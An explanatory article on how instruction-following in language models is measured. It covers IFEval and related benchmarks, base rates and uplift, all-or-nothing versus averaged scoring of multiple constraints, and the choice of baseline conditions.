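# Composite success criteria for evaluating whether language models follow instructions

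## Scoring instructions against what a model does without them

Instruction following is the extent to which a language model does what its prompt specifies. Most prompts contain a task, such as writing a blog post about sleep, and many add an *instruction*, which is text describing how the model should behave, apart from the task itself. A *constraint* is one checkable requirement inside an instruction, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Researchers usually measure instruction following by sending a model many prompts with constraints, checking each response, and reporting the share that pass.

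Many evaluations count a model as following an instruction only if its behaviour changes in the right way compared with a baseline, such as the same prompt without the instruction. Often several such changes must occur together. A *composite criterion* is a rule that counts success only when several checks or comparisons all come out right. Evaluations use such rules because the simple pass rate has a weakness, which the field's most popular benchmark illustrates well.

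### How IFEval scores a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. The benchmark uses only constraints that a short program can check, because human raters are slow and expensive, and a *judge*, a language model that decides whether a response satisfies a requirement, can be wrong. The 25 types of constraint include length requirements in words, sentences or paragraphs, required or forbidden words, a specified language or letter case, JSON output, a ban on commas, and a prescribed closing phrase.

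Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by appending one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then edited every prompt by hand. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 of the resulting prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, for a total of 834 constraints.

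The strict check runs the program on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which fails some responses unfairly. For example, if a prompt demands the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the match. The loose check runs the same program on eight versions of the response and passes it if any version passes. These are the original and the seven versions made by removing the font markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of them. The loose check can wrongly pass a response that breaks a word limit, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

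Each check yields two percentages, the share of constraints that the responses meet and the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Zhou and colleagues call a single constraint an "instruction", so their "instruction-level" accuracy is the score per constraint. GPT-4, which they tested in November 2023, scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per constraint on the strict check, and 79.3% and 85.4% on the loose one. The highest of these four scores is 8.5 points above the lowest, though all four come from the same responses. Later papers use different scores, so "IFEval score" is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which one it means. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, while *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the loose score per constraint.

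Models have since come close to the top of the scale. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. They also wrote variants of each prompt, with new wording, an added distraction or a slightly different requirement, and gave credit only if the model passed all ten prompts in a group. On that test GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its score, leaving about 78%.

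Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. At its launch, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Scores have since risen considerably, though unevenly. Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3% on *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Ai2, the institute that built IFBench, reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index.

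### Compliance that would have happened anyway

All of these figures are *compliance rates*, meaning the share of responses that satisfy the requirement, whatever the reason. A response can therefore count as compliant even if the instruction had no effect on it, as an example from the IFEval paper shows. The prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and adds that the answer should use less than 487 words. The response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about ten words, and it passes. It would almost certainly have passed without the limit, since few models would write 487 words about three facts.

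Prohibitions often have the same defect. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports compliance for two models of seven and eight billion parameters, with 120 responses for each ban. Both models scored 100% on a ban on bullet points and lists. Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% on a ban on semicolons, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 83.3%. Many ordinary answers contain no semicolons, so Llama's perfect score could come from following the ban or from a style that rarely uses them. Llama scored only 65.8% on a ban on colons, which the paper attributes to the model's habitual use of headers such as "Step 1:". The paper uses these rates to confirm that the responses it studied obeyed the bans, and they are good enough for that purpose, but it is hard to tell from them how much the bans changed the responses.

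The same difficulty arises with software agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined context files, in which programmers tell a coding agent how to work on a project, and compared 2,053 instructions with the commits (recorded changes to the code) to which they applied. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. This split could mean that agents obeyed some instructions and ignored others, or that they ignored the files altogether and about half of the instructions happened to describe what they would have done anyway.

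An evaluator needs a second set of runs to separate these readings. The model receives the instruction under test in the *instructed condition* and usually receives the same prompts without it in the *baseline condition*, though other baselines are possible. The *base rate* is the compliance rate in the baseline condition when that condition omits the instruction, and the *uplift* is the compliance rate in the instructed condition minus the base rate.

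Work on activation steering, which alters a model's output by changing its internal activations, often includes both conditions. Researchers commonly derive the change from pairs of prompts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, for instance, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) train on pairs that differ only in the attribute they want to produce. The clearest measured base rate for IFEval comes from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which ran four small models on 163 IFEval examples about output format. With the constraint in the prompt, between 60% and 90% of responses passed the loose check. Without it, about 10% still passed by accident, for example because a sentence happened to need no comma. Including the constraint therefore raised the pass rate by about 50 to 80 percentage points.

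That result is reassuring for those prompts and those 2024 models, but it does not apply to all of IFEval. The format subset has many requirements that responses seldom meet by chance, such as valid JSON, text entirely in lowercase, or a reply in Punjabi. Responses should meet word limits and avoid forbidden words by chance much more often.

A base rate can also shift for reasons unrelated to the instruction. When Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before answering, IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models, and Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Some failures occurred because models added explanations and other extras that broke a word limit or a ban on commas. If step-by-step prompts lengthen answers even without a constraint, they lower the base rate too, and part of the 16-point loss is a change of style. We can't tell from this comparison whether they do, because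 both sides included the constraints.

The base rate depends mostly on how much of a model's ordinary output the requirement permits. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an instruction by the set of responses that satisfy it, and they classify pairs of instructions by whether one set contains the other, the two partly overlap, or they share nothing. An instruction's set can be compared with a model's default output in the same way. A limit of 487 words permits nearly everything a model would write about the ice rink by default, whereas a requirement to use JSON permits almost none of it.

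The number in a constraint can matter as much as its type. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word requirement and varied the requested number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. The success of one model, Qwen3-8B, depended heavily on the number, so a benchmark's compliance rate partly reflects which numbers its designers chose.

Designers can lower the base rate by choosing requirements that go against what models usually do. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) does this deliberately, with instructions that conflict with conventions learned in training. IFBench does it in places, for example by requiring two statements for every question in the response. The headline IFBench score is still a compliance rate with no base rate subtracted.

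### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts with one constraint each, and 80% of responses comply when the instruction is included, compared with 65% when it is left out. A leaderboard would show 80%, but the uplift is 15 points. We can't tell from these two rates alone how many of the 100 prompts the instruction made a difference on.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each prompt is one of four kinds. The model complies with or without the instruction (share *a*), only with it (*b*), never (*c*), or only without it (*d*). The compliance rate with the instruction is *a* + *b* = 80, the base rate is *a* + *d* = 65, and the four shares add up to 100. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* − *d* = 15. The uplift is the share of prompts where the instruction caused compliance minus the share where it prevented it, and many pairs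 of values have that difference.

No share can be negative, so *d* is at least 0 and *b* is at least 15. The instruction can repair only the 35 prompts on which the model fails without it, so *b* is at most 35. The table shows both extremes and the case between them in which compliance with the instruction is statistically independent of compliance without it.

| Kind of prompt | Fewest "only when told" | Independent | Most "only when told" |
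|---|---|---|---|
| Complies either way | 65% | 52% | 45% |
| Complies only when told | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| Never complies | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| Complies only when not told | 0% | 13% | 20% |

Every column gives a compliance rate of 80% with the instruction and 65% without it. In the left-hand column, the instruction never does harm. In the right-hand column, it changes the outcome on 55 prompts, 35 for the better and 20 for the worse, so the model is much less predictable. In every column, at least 45 of the 80 successes come from prompts on which the model would have complied anyway. In general, if *p* is the compliance rate with the instruction and *q* is the base rate, the "only when told" share is at least *p* − *q* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*.

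The right-hand column is more realistic for some constraints than for others. A request for JSON seems unlikely to stop a model from writing JSON, but a ban on a word might prompt the model to use it, because the ban has to name the word. Stolfo and colleagues found a related effect when they derived steering vectors from instructions to leave a word out. Adding such a vector raised the probability of the word, so they had to subtract a vector for including it instead. This result concerns vectors rather than written bans, but it makes the fourth kind of prompt more plausible.

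An evaluator can narrow the range by running each prompt in both conditions and keeping the results paired, instead of reporting two averages. Stolfo and colleagues generated text by always taking the most probable next token, and with that method one run per condition nearly settles which kind a prompt is. With random sampling, suppose every prompt has an 80% chance of a compliant output when the instruction is included and a 65% chance when it is left out. One run per condition would then, on average, reproduce the middle column of the table, and the instruction would seem to hurt compliance on 13% of prompts even though it improved the odds on all of them.

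### The parts of a composite criterion

Uplift compares one check across two conditions. A composite criterion puts more into the rule. A team that tests the instruction "answer in at most three sentences" might count a model as following it only if compliance is at least ten points above the base rate, compliance falls below the base rate when the prompt asks for a long answer instead, and the answers stay as accurate as before. To reach a verdict by such a rule, the team has to settle five matters:

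1. The checks that must pass together. Compliance can rise while something else gets worse: training by Pyatkin and colleagues took one model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.
2. The baseline. It may be the prompt without the instruction, or a *reversed condition* in which the model receives the opposite instruction. A *weak baseline* is so easy to beat that beating it says little about following the instruction.
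3. The arithmetic of the comparison. A move from 65% to 80% is a gain of 15 points, a ratio of 1.23, or 43% of the distance that was left to 100%.
4. The noise. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and this *prediction noise* can produce a change of several points on a small benchmark with no help from the instruction.
5. The pass mark, which fixes how large a change has to be before it counts as success.

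## Requiring several checks to pass at once

A single response often has to pass many checks. A prompt might ask for a blog post of at least 400 words with exactly two bullet points, no commas, a title and several required keywords. An evaluator who runs ten such checks has to combine ten pass-or-fail results into one verdict. Combining them needs no baseline condition, but the method used can affect a score more than the choice of model does.

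### Two ways to combine the checks

Suppose there are *N* responses, and response *i* passes *s*ᵢ of its *K*ᵢ checks. Benchmarks usually report one or both of these scores:

- average score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*s*ᵢ / *K*ᵢ)
- all-or-nothing score = (1/*N*) × (number of responses for which *s*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ)

A response that passes nine of ten checks adds 0.9 to the first sum and nothing to the second.

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both average and all-or-nothing scores for coding agents on 217 programming tasks. The agent's rules come from several places, including the system prompt, the user's request and files in the code repository. Each task has about 33 yes-or-no checks, and three language models judge the record of the agent's actions against them. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models, had an average score of 85.6% and an all-or-nothing score of 28.1%. The weakest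 models scored about 80% and 10% on the same two measures. The best model's two scores therefore differed by more than 57 points, while the average scores of all eight models lay within six points of each other.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 instructions for 50 real agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each. QwQ-32B fully followed 27.2% of the instructions, more than any other model, but o1-mini had the highest average score, 59.8%. DeepSeek-R1 also had a higher average score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57.9% to 56.6%) but fully followed fewer instructions (22.2% to 24.9%).

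Both benchmarks' figures leave out conditional constraints whose condition never arose, such as a rule about Markdown in a response that uses none. Counting these as passes would raise the average even though they required nothing of the response. The benchmarks also calculate their averages slightly differently. AgentIF's is the share of all constraints met across the benchmark, which gives more weight to instructions with more constraints. If one response passes two checks out of two and another passes five out of ten, the formula above gives 75%, whereas pooling the checks gives 7 out of 12, or 58%.

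### The arithmetic of ten constraints

If a model meets each of *n* constraints independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten constraints, 95% success on each gives 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, success on all ten, and 90% on each gives 35%, so a 5-point gap between two models on individual constraints becomes a 25-point gap on the full set.

All-or-nothing scoring widens the gaps between models near the top of the scale but shrinks them among weaker models. If one model meets each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, their all-or-nothing scores are 0.6% and 0.1%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to about half a point.

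Failures are rarely fully independent. A model that misreads the prompt may break several constraints in the same response, which lowers the all-or-nothing score less than the same number of independent failures would. The table shows the range of possible scores for ten constraints.

| Success on each constraint | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
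| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| Gap | 50 points | 25 points | 5 points |

In the left-hand column, each constraint fails on a different set of responses, so if ten constraints each fail 5% of the time, half of the responses fail a constraint. In the right-hand column, all the constraints fail on the same 5% of responses. Models can also differ in how their failures cluster, so one that meets 90% of constraints could have a better all-or-nothing score than one that meets 95%. This is how rankings like those in AgentIF can reverse.

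OctoBench's check results are far from independent. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 85.6% on individual checks and had an all-or-nothing score of 28.1%. With 33 independent checks, that average would give an all-or-nothing score of about 0.6%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain the gap without any other link between the checks. If the model passed every check on an easy 30% of tasks and 80% of the checks on the rest, its average would be 86% and its all-or-nothing score about 30%. The two published scores aren't enough to distinguish this case from one in which every task is equally hard and the agent occasionally fails many checks at once.

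### How success falls as constraints multiply

IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt and uses different tasks for different numbers of constraints, so it can't isolate the effect of adding more. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built ManyIFEval to isolate this effect. They wrote ten prompts for each of 216 IFEval task descriptions, with one to ten constraints. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, dropping those that clash easily or that models rarely satisfy. A program checks every constraint. The table shows some of their results, and its last column gives the score expected if failures were independent.

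| Model | One constraint | Ten constraints, average | Ten constraints, all met | Average to the tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0% | 0.3% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is better evidence of how the scores behave than of what models can do today. Four of the five score nearly the same with one constraint but very differently with ten. The last two columns are close, which suggests that failures in ManyIFEval are nearly independent. Some gap is normal even when failures are fully independent, because constraints differ in difficulty. If a model always meets five constraints and meets each of the other five half the time, its average is 75%, but its chance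 of meeting all ten is 3%, rather than the 6% expected if it met each constraint 75% of the time.

Harada and colleagues then asked whether an evaluator could predict the all-or-nothing score. One method multiplies the success rates that each constraint has when it is the only one in the prompt. With ten constraints, this method's predictions differed from the true score by 34 points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they instead multiplied each constraint's success rate in prompts with all ten constraints. The first method fails mainly because each constraint is harder to satisfy when the prompt contains others. The second is less useful as a forecast, since the evaluator has to run the ten-constraint prompts to get the rates. Its small error is also less impressive because three of the six models in this test scored below 5% with ten constraints.

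A logistic regression with the number of constraints as its only input gives a more practical forecast. In this model, each added constraint changes the log-odds of full success by the same amount. After fitting it to prompts with one to nine constraints, Harada and colleagues predicted the score for ten with an average error of 3 points. The error was 15 points when the training data went only up to five constraints, so results on prompts with few constraints are a poor guide to results on prompts with many.

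### Which check failed

An all-or-nothing score doesn't show which check failed, and sometimes a single check accounts for nearly every failure. Harada and colleagues found such a case in their second benchmark, StyleMBPP, which adds up to six style rules to Python problems. With all six rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average score of 80% and an all-or-nothing score of 1%. It kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of responses when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when all six applied, so the other five rules must have averaged about 96%. If their failures were independent, removing the line limit would have raised the all-or-nothing score from 1% to about 80%.

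The scores for fewer rules suggest that Claude has trouble following the line limit together with one other rule. If the six rules appeared equally often in every combination, the share of prompts without a given pair would be 93%, 80%, 60%, 33% and 0% for two to six rules. Claude's all-or-nothing scores fell in a similar pattern, at 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%, and were somewhat lower than those shares for two to five rules. The other rule may be the one that requires a licence notice, since it adds long sentences of fixed legal text. Harada and colleagues don't test this explanation. It is possible to follow both rules at once, because GPT-4o satisfied all six in 68% of responses.

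Results for pairs of constraints can show which ones clash. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints each. For every pair of constraints, it gives the share of responses that satisfy both. An evaluator can compare this share with the product of the two separate compliance rates. If the share is much lower, satisfying one constraint tends to come at the expense of the other. The paper also measures compliance by position in the list and finds that some models comply more often with constraints near the beginning or the end.

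Averages can also conceal a trade-off. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) had models turn written descriptions into sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between parts of a system. Two judges scored the diagrams on several criteria, which were weighted equally in the overall score. Changes to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for logic from 67.7 to 80.6, but its overall score fell. The diagrams had presumably become worse in another respect, such as completeness. A team trying to improve the logic would have discarded a change that did so if it had watched only the overall score.

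For the same reason, AgentIF's breakdown by constraint type is more useful to a developer than its headline scores. o1-mini, which had the highest average score, met 66.1% of formatting constraints, 43.2% of constraints on tool use, and 37.5% of constraints that applied only under some condition.

### Joining constraints with other requirements

A composite criterion can combine checks from several prompts, as the ten-prompt test from the previous section does. Dong and colleagues call this test reliable@10, where reliable@*k* is 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts in a group and 0 otherwise. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups. Each contains an IFEval prompt, three rewordings, three versions with an extra requirement that doesn't count towards the score, and three with a changed constraint or task.

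Tests of 46 models found drops of up to 61.8% from the ordinary IFEval score. That largest relative drop was for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which fell 36 points, from 58.0% to 22.2%. Zhou and Shbita overstate the effect of wording when they cite 61.8% as the amount scores can fall when someone rephrases or reorders a prompt, because six of the nine variants change more than the wording. Those six also lowered scores more. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an extra requirement and 88.7% for those with a changed constraint or task.

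The comparison is also between passing one prompt and passing all ten in a group. If GPT-5 passed every version as often as the originals (95.9%) and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. Its actual score of 78.4% is therefore consistent with variants that are no harder on average than the originals. Reliable@10 does show that GPT-5 fails at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups, which can't be seen from the ordinary score. It also changes the order of models, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th to 7th among the 26 open models.

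Another useful check is whether the model did the task at all, which IFEval does not test. One of its prompts asks for a story that uses the letter "i" at most twice, and a one-letter response would pass. Zhou and Shbita found that a program that always outputs "AAA" scores 17.6 on IFEval, close to the 19.7 scored by GPT-2, an early language model.

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks, each with about seven constraints on matters such as error handling, security and documentation. Its C2A score is the share of responses in which the code is completely correct and meets every constraint.

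| Model | Average share of constraints met | All constraints met | All met and code correct (C2A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |

Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B score equally on constraints but differ by seven points on C2A. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of fully compliant responses that were also correct, which is 60% for Phi-4 and 49% for Qwen3-8B. Readers can calculate this only because Gunnu and colleagues published the component scores along with the composite. A weakness of the score is that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged both correctness and constraints by reading the code, with no tests to run it against. If it misunderstands a program, both judgments can be wrong.

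### Names that do not match

Zhou and Shbita list inconsistent metrics among the main problems in evaluating complex instructions, because scores from different benchmarks often can't be compared. Comparison is even harder when benchmarks use the same name for different metrics. CSR is an average in two of the benchmarks above but an all-or-nothing score in CIFE, and "prompt-level accuracy" has opposite meanings in ManyIFEval and MOSAIC.

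| Source | Name of the average score | Name of the all-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | CSR | ISR |
| Qi and colleagues | CSR | ISR |
| Gunnu and colleagues | SSR | CSR |
| Harada and colleagues | Instruction-level accuracy | Prompt-level accuracy |
| Purpura and colleagues | Prompt-level accuracy | None |

Purpura and colleagues introduce their metric as an estimate of how many perfectly compliant responses to expect, although their formula gives the average share of constraints met. On the all-or-nothing score, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 28.1% in OctoBench and o3-mini gets 84.0% in CIFE, even though their reported CSRs are similar, at 85.6% and 84.0%. The all-or-nothing scores are also hard to compare, because OctoBench has nearly five times as many checks per task as CIFE and follows an agent through a long series of actions.

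### Strict scoring and partial credit

The main argument for strict scoring is that a user usually needs every requirement met. In an example from CIFE, a model writes a registration service with the requested libraries and safe database queries, but the code doesn't validate its input and stores passwords as plain text. The code earns half marks on an average score even though it isn't safe to use.

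Strict scoring also makes accidental success rarer. If a model would meet each of ten constraints 65% of the time without being asked, and the constraints were independent, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. The all-or-nothing score also stays the same if designers split one requirement into three checks that together demand the same thing, whereas an average would give that requirement three times the weight.

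Partial credit is better for tracking progress, particularly in weak models. Gemma 2 2B scored zero on ManyIFEval's strict measure when given eight or more constraints, so small improvements there would not change the score. The choice of score can also change which model seems to improve more. Ding and colleagues told agents which checks they had failed and let them try again. ChatGLM-4.6 gained less than MiniMax-M2.1 on the average score (2.7 points against 5.5) but more on the all-or-nothing score (16.8 against 10.1). This may be because more of ChatGLM's runs had been one or two checks short of a full pass.

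Errors in the checks also affect strict scores more than average scores. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of satisfied checks, independently of each other, a perfect response to 33 checks has a 28% chance of failing, while the average score for such responses would drop by one point. Lenient judges instead make strict scores too high. On ManyIFEval prompts with ten constraints, GPT-4o met all ten in 21% of responses according to the benchmark's program, but in 66% according to GPT-4o acting as judge. Zhou and Shbita recommend using programs to check whatever they can, such as format and syntax, and judges only for narrow questions of meaning. This advice matters more as the number of checks that must all pass increases.

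## Choosing the baseline condition

After choosing the checks a response must pass, an evaluator has to decide what to compare the result with. The obvious baseline, the same prompt without the instruction, differs from the original in several ways. It is shorter, lacks words that the model might have repeated, and may lack the only hint about the form of the answer. A model that writes shorter answers after reading "answer in at most three sentences" might have done the same after any added sentence about style. To test such an explanation, the evaluator needs a baseline that keeps the suspected cause and drops the rest of the instruction.

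| Baseline | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The model would have complied anyway | Any added text might have had the same effect |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | A longer prompt was enough to cause the change | The model may react to the topic of the instruction without grasping what it asks |
| Opposite instruction | The model reacts to the topic but not to what the instruction asks | Only one of the two instructions may have had an effect |
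| Random guessing among valid outputs | A valid answer format explains the score | The model may know the task without the instruction |
| A simple method that never reads the instruction | The habit or shortcut built into that method explains the score | Other shortcuts may explain it |

Evaluators can often calculate the scores of guessing and instruction-blind methods without extra runs of the model. Some evaluations need a different kind of baseline, such as the reference setting without conflicts in IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions.

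### Leaving the instruction out

Models can meet many constraints they never see. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied writing prompts that combine a main task, such as a news story about a student protest, with 39 constraints. A language model had derived the constraints from existing articles, a common method because it guarantees that at least one response can satisfy them all. The team then gave GPT-4.1 Mini only the main tasks and checked its articles against the constraints.

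These articles met 19% to 30% of the constraints drawn from a single source article, depending on the genre, and 53% to 61% of the constraints written to fit two similar articles at once. One constraint of the second kind required "detailed accounts of the middle portion of events", which almost any news story contains. The table gives the figures for news.

| Source of the constraints | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3 8B | Articles written without the constraints |
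|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7% | 50.7% | 23.4% |
| Two similar articles | 95.1% | 57.9% | 53.4% |

By compliance alone, both models are better at following the constraints drawn from two articles. After subtracting the last column, they are worse at following them, with a margin of 42 points instead of 66 for GPT-5 Mini and less than 5 instead of 27 for Llama-3 8B. The subtraction is approximate because GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the baseline articles and each model writes differently.

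Sharma and colleagues used the baseline to fix the benchmark. They had a model rewrite only the constraints that the baseline article had met, to make them harder. GPT-5 Mini's compliance with the constraints from two articles then fell from 95.1% to 78.2%, and Llama-3 8B's fell from 57.9% to 38.1%. Rewriting every constraint lowered the scores further, to 71.8% and 27.6%, but two human raters found the results slightly less natural. The evidence for that difference in naturalness is weak, because it rests on about 50 judgments per method and the raters agreed only 60% of the time.

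A no-instruction baseline doesn't reveal when a model satisfies a constraint by copying its text. One constraint drawn from a single article required the story to name the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser of a protest. A model would almost never name that body without the instruction, so the base rate is near zero and the uplift is near 100 points, even though the model only has to repeat the name. The version drawn from two articles requires the involvement of "student government or community groups", so the model has to choose which groups to write about.

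The benchmark also tests for superficial compliance by summarizing each response to a quarter of its length and checking the summary against the same constraints. On hardened single-article constraints for news, GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 78.8% to 29.3%. This drop alone is not strong evidence of superficial compliance, because a text that short may be unable to satisfy as many constraints. When GPT-5 Mini was asked to write only 125 words in the first place, it met 37.1%, so length could account for about 42 of the 50 points lost. Llama-3 8B fell from 31.2% to 6.5% but scored 21.2% when asked for a short article, so length leaves more than half of its loss unexplained.

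### Adding irrelevant text

Replacing the instruction with irrelevant text removes its meaning but keeps the prompt about the same length. Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave the classic demonstration of this baseline's value in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They gave models pairs of sentences and measured how often they correctly judged whether the second followed from the first. Some prompts explained this task properly, for example by asking "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Others gave a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. The remaining prompts contained only the two sentences.

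Most of the tests used a few labelled examples, either to train the model first or as part of the prompt. In this setting, proper instructions didn't significantly beat irrelevant text for any of the eight models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They did beat the bare sentences for seven of the eight, so that comparison alone would have suggested that the models used the instructions. Part of the instructions' advantage over the bare sentences may have come from layout. For ALBERT, the smallest model, some prompts without added text caught up with the instructions after 32 examples, including one that placed the answer slot between the two sentences.

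A model can infer the task from labelled examples, so instructions make less difference when examples are provided. Tests without examples therefore show the effect of instructions more clearly, and their results were mixed. T0++, a model trained on many written prompts, scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar. It scored 72% when the prompt was an irrelevant complaint about inflections in Middle English. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind of prompt, so the meaning of the instructions did affect its performance.

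Webson and Pavlick considered whether the models had ignored the prompts. They rejected this explanation because accuracy differed between some kinds of prompt, such as irrelevant text and no text. The models are five years old, so the results are poor evidence about current ones. But the results do show how researchers who use no text as the baseline can attribute an effect to an instruction when other text would have had the same effect.

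Irrelevant text can also exaggerate the instruction's effect, because it may distract the model and lower compliance, much as extra requirements slightly lowered GPT-5's scores in IFEval++. Suppose compliance is 65% with no added text, 60% with irrelevant text and 80% with the instruction. The instruction's apparent effect is 15 points against the first baseline and 20 against the second. An evaluator who reports only the 20 points counts the 5 points lost to distraction as a benefit of the instruction.

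### Guessing in the right format

A model can also gain many points just by learning what an answer should look like. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks with written instructions so that it can follow instructions for new ones. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. For classification tasks, they compared it with a program that picked randomly from the permitted labels.

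| System | Answers that were valid labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5 without instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| Random guessing among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |

Tuning appears to add 30 points when the baseline is the untuned model, but less than half a point when the baseline is guessing. It also more than triples the untuned model's score, though low base rates inflate such ratios. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, which is 39 points above the untuned model but only about 9 above guessing.

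When the untuned model gave a valid label, it was correct about as often as expected by chance. Dividing 12.8 by 27 gives roughly 47% correct among its valid answers, though this is approximate because both figures are averages over tasks. The untuned model is therefore a reasonable baseline for the claim that tuning makes the output more usable, but a weak one for the claim that tuning teaches the model to carry out the instructions.

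One objection is that giving a valid label is part of following the instruction. Kung and Peng's other experiments help show how much the models used beyond the labels. They removed everything from the task descriptions except the list of labels, and models trained and tested on these stripped versions scored almost as well on classification. But Alpaca, a chat-style model that they tested without further training, scored 3.4 points lower on classification with the stripped descriptions and 9.6 points lower on tasks that required free text, for which the stripped version contained no description at all.

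Comparison with guessing can also make a model look less capable than it is. T0, another instruction-tuned model, got 34.0% of the classification answers right, worse than chance, because only 65% of its answers were valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%, ahead of both guessing and a tuned T5 under the same restriction (47.1%). An evaluator who reports format and correctness separately can tell a model that doesn't know the answer from one that words it badly. Open-ended writing has no list of labels to guess from, but a fixed output, such as that of the program that always writes "AAA", can serve as a similar baseline.

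### Giving the opposite instruction

An opposite instruction has roughly the same length, topic and vocabulary as the original, so a difference between their results is more likely to come from their meaning. But that difference can overstate the original instruction's effect. Suppose 65% of a model's answers have at most three sentences by default, 80% do when the prompt asks for this, and 30% do when it asks for more than three. The two instructions produce results 50 points apart, but the original raised the rate by only 15. If the model had ignored the request for short answers, the gap would still have been 35 points. A reversed condition like this, which the search benchmark InfoSearch applies to rankings, is therefore most useful alongside a condition with no instruction.

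Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, used opposite instructions to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into robot movements. When a simulated robot arm failed at a task, another model watched the video and wrote a correction, such as where to grip the object. The researchers then reran the episode with the correction, with an inverted version of it, or with no correction and a new random seed. For three general-purpose models, with 390 failures between them, reruns succeeded 12.8% of the time with the correction, 11.8% with the inverted correction, and 28.2% with no correction. The correction would look modestly helpful if it were compared only with the first attempts, all of which had failed.

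Selecting only failures guarantees a baseline of zero, so almost any second attempt will beat it. The retry also changed the random seed while the corrected runs kept the old one, so the gap between them doesn't come from the text alone. The correction and its inversion both kept the original seed, so comparing them avoids this problem. The difference between those two wasn't statistically significant for any of the models.

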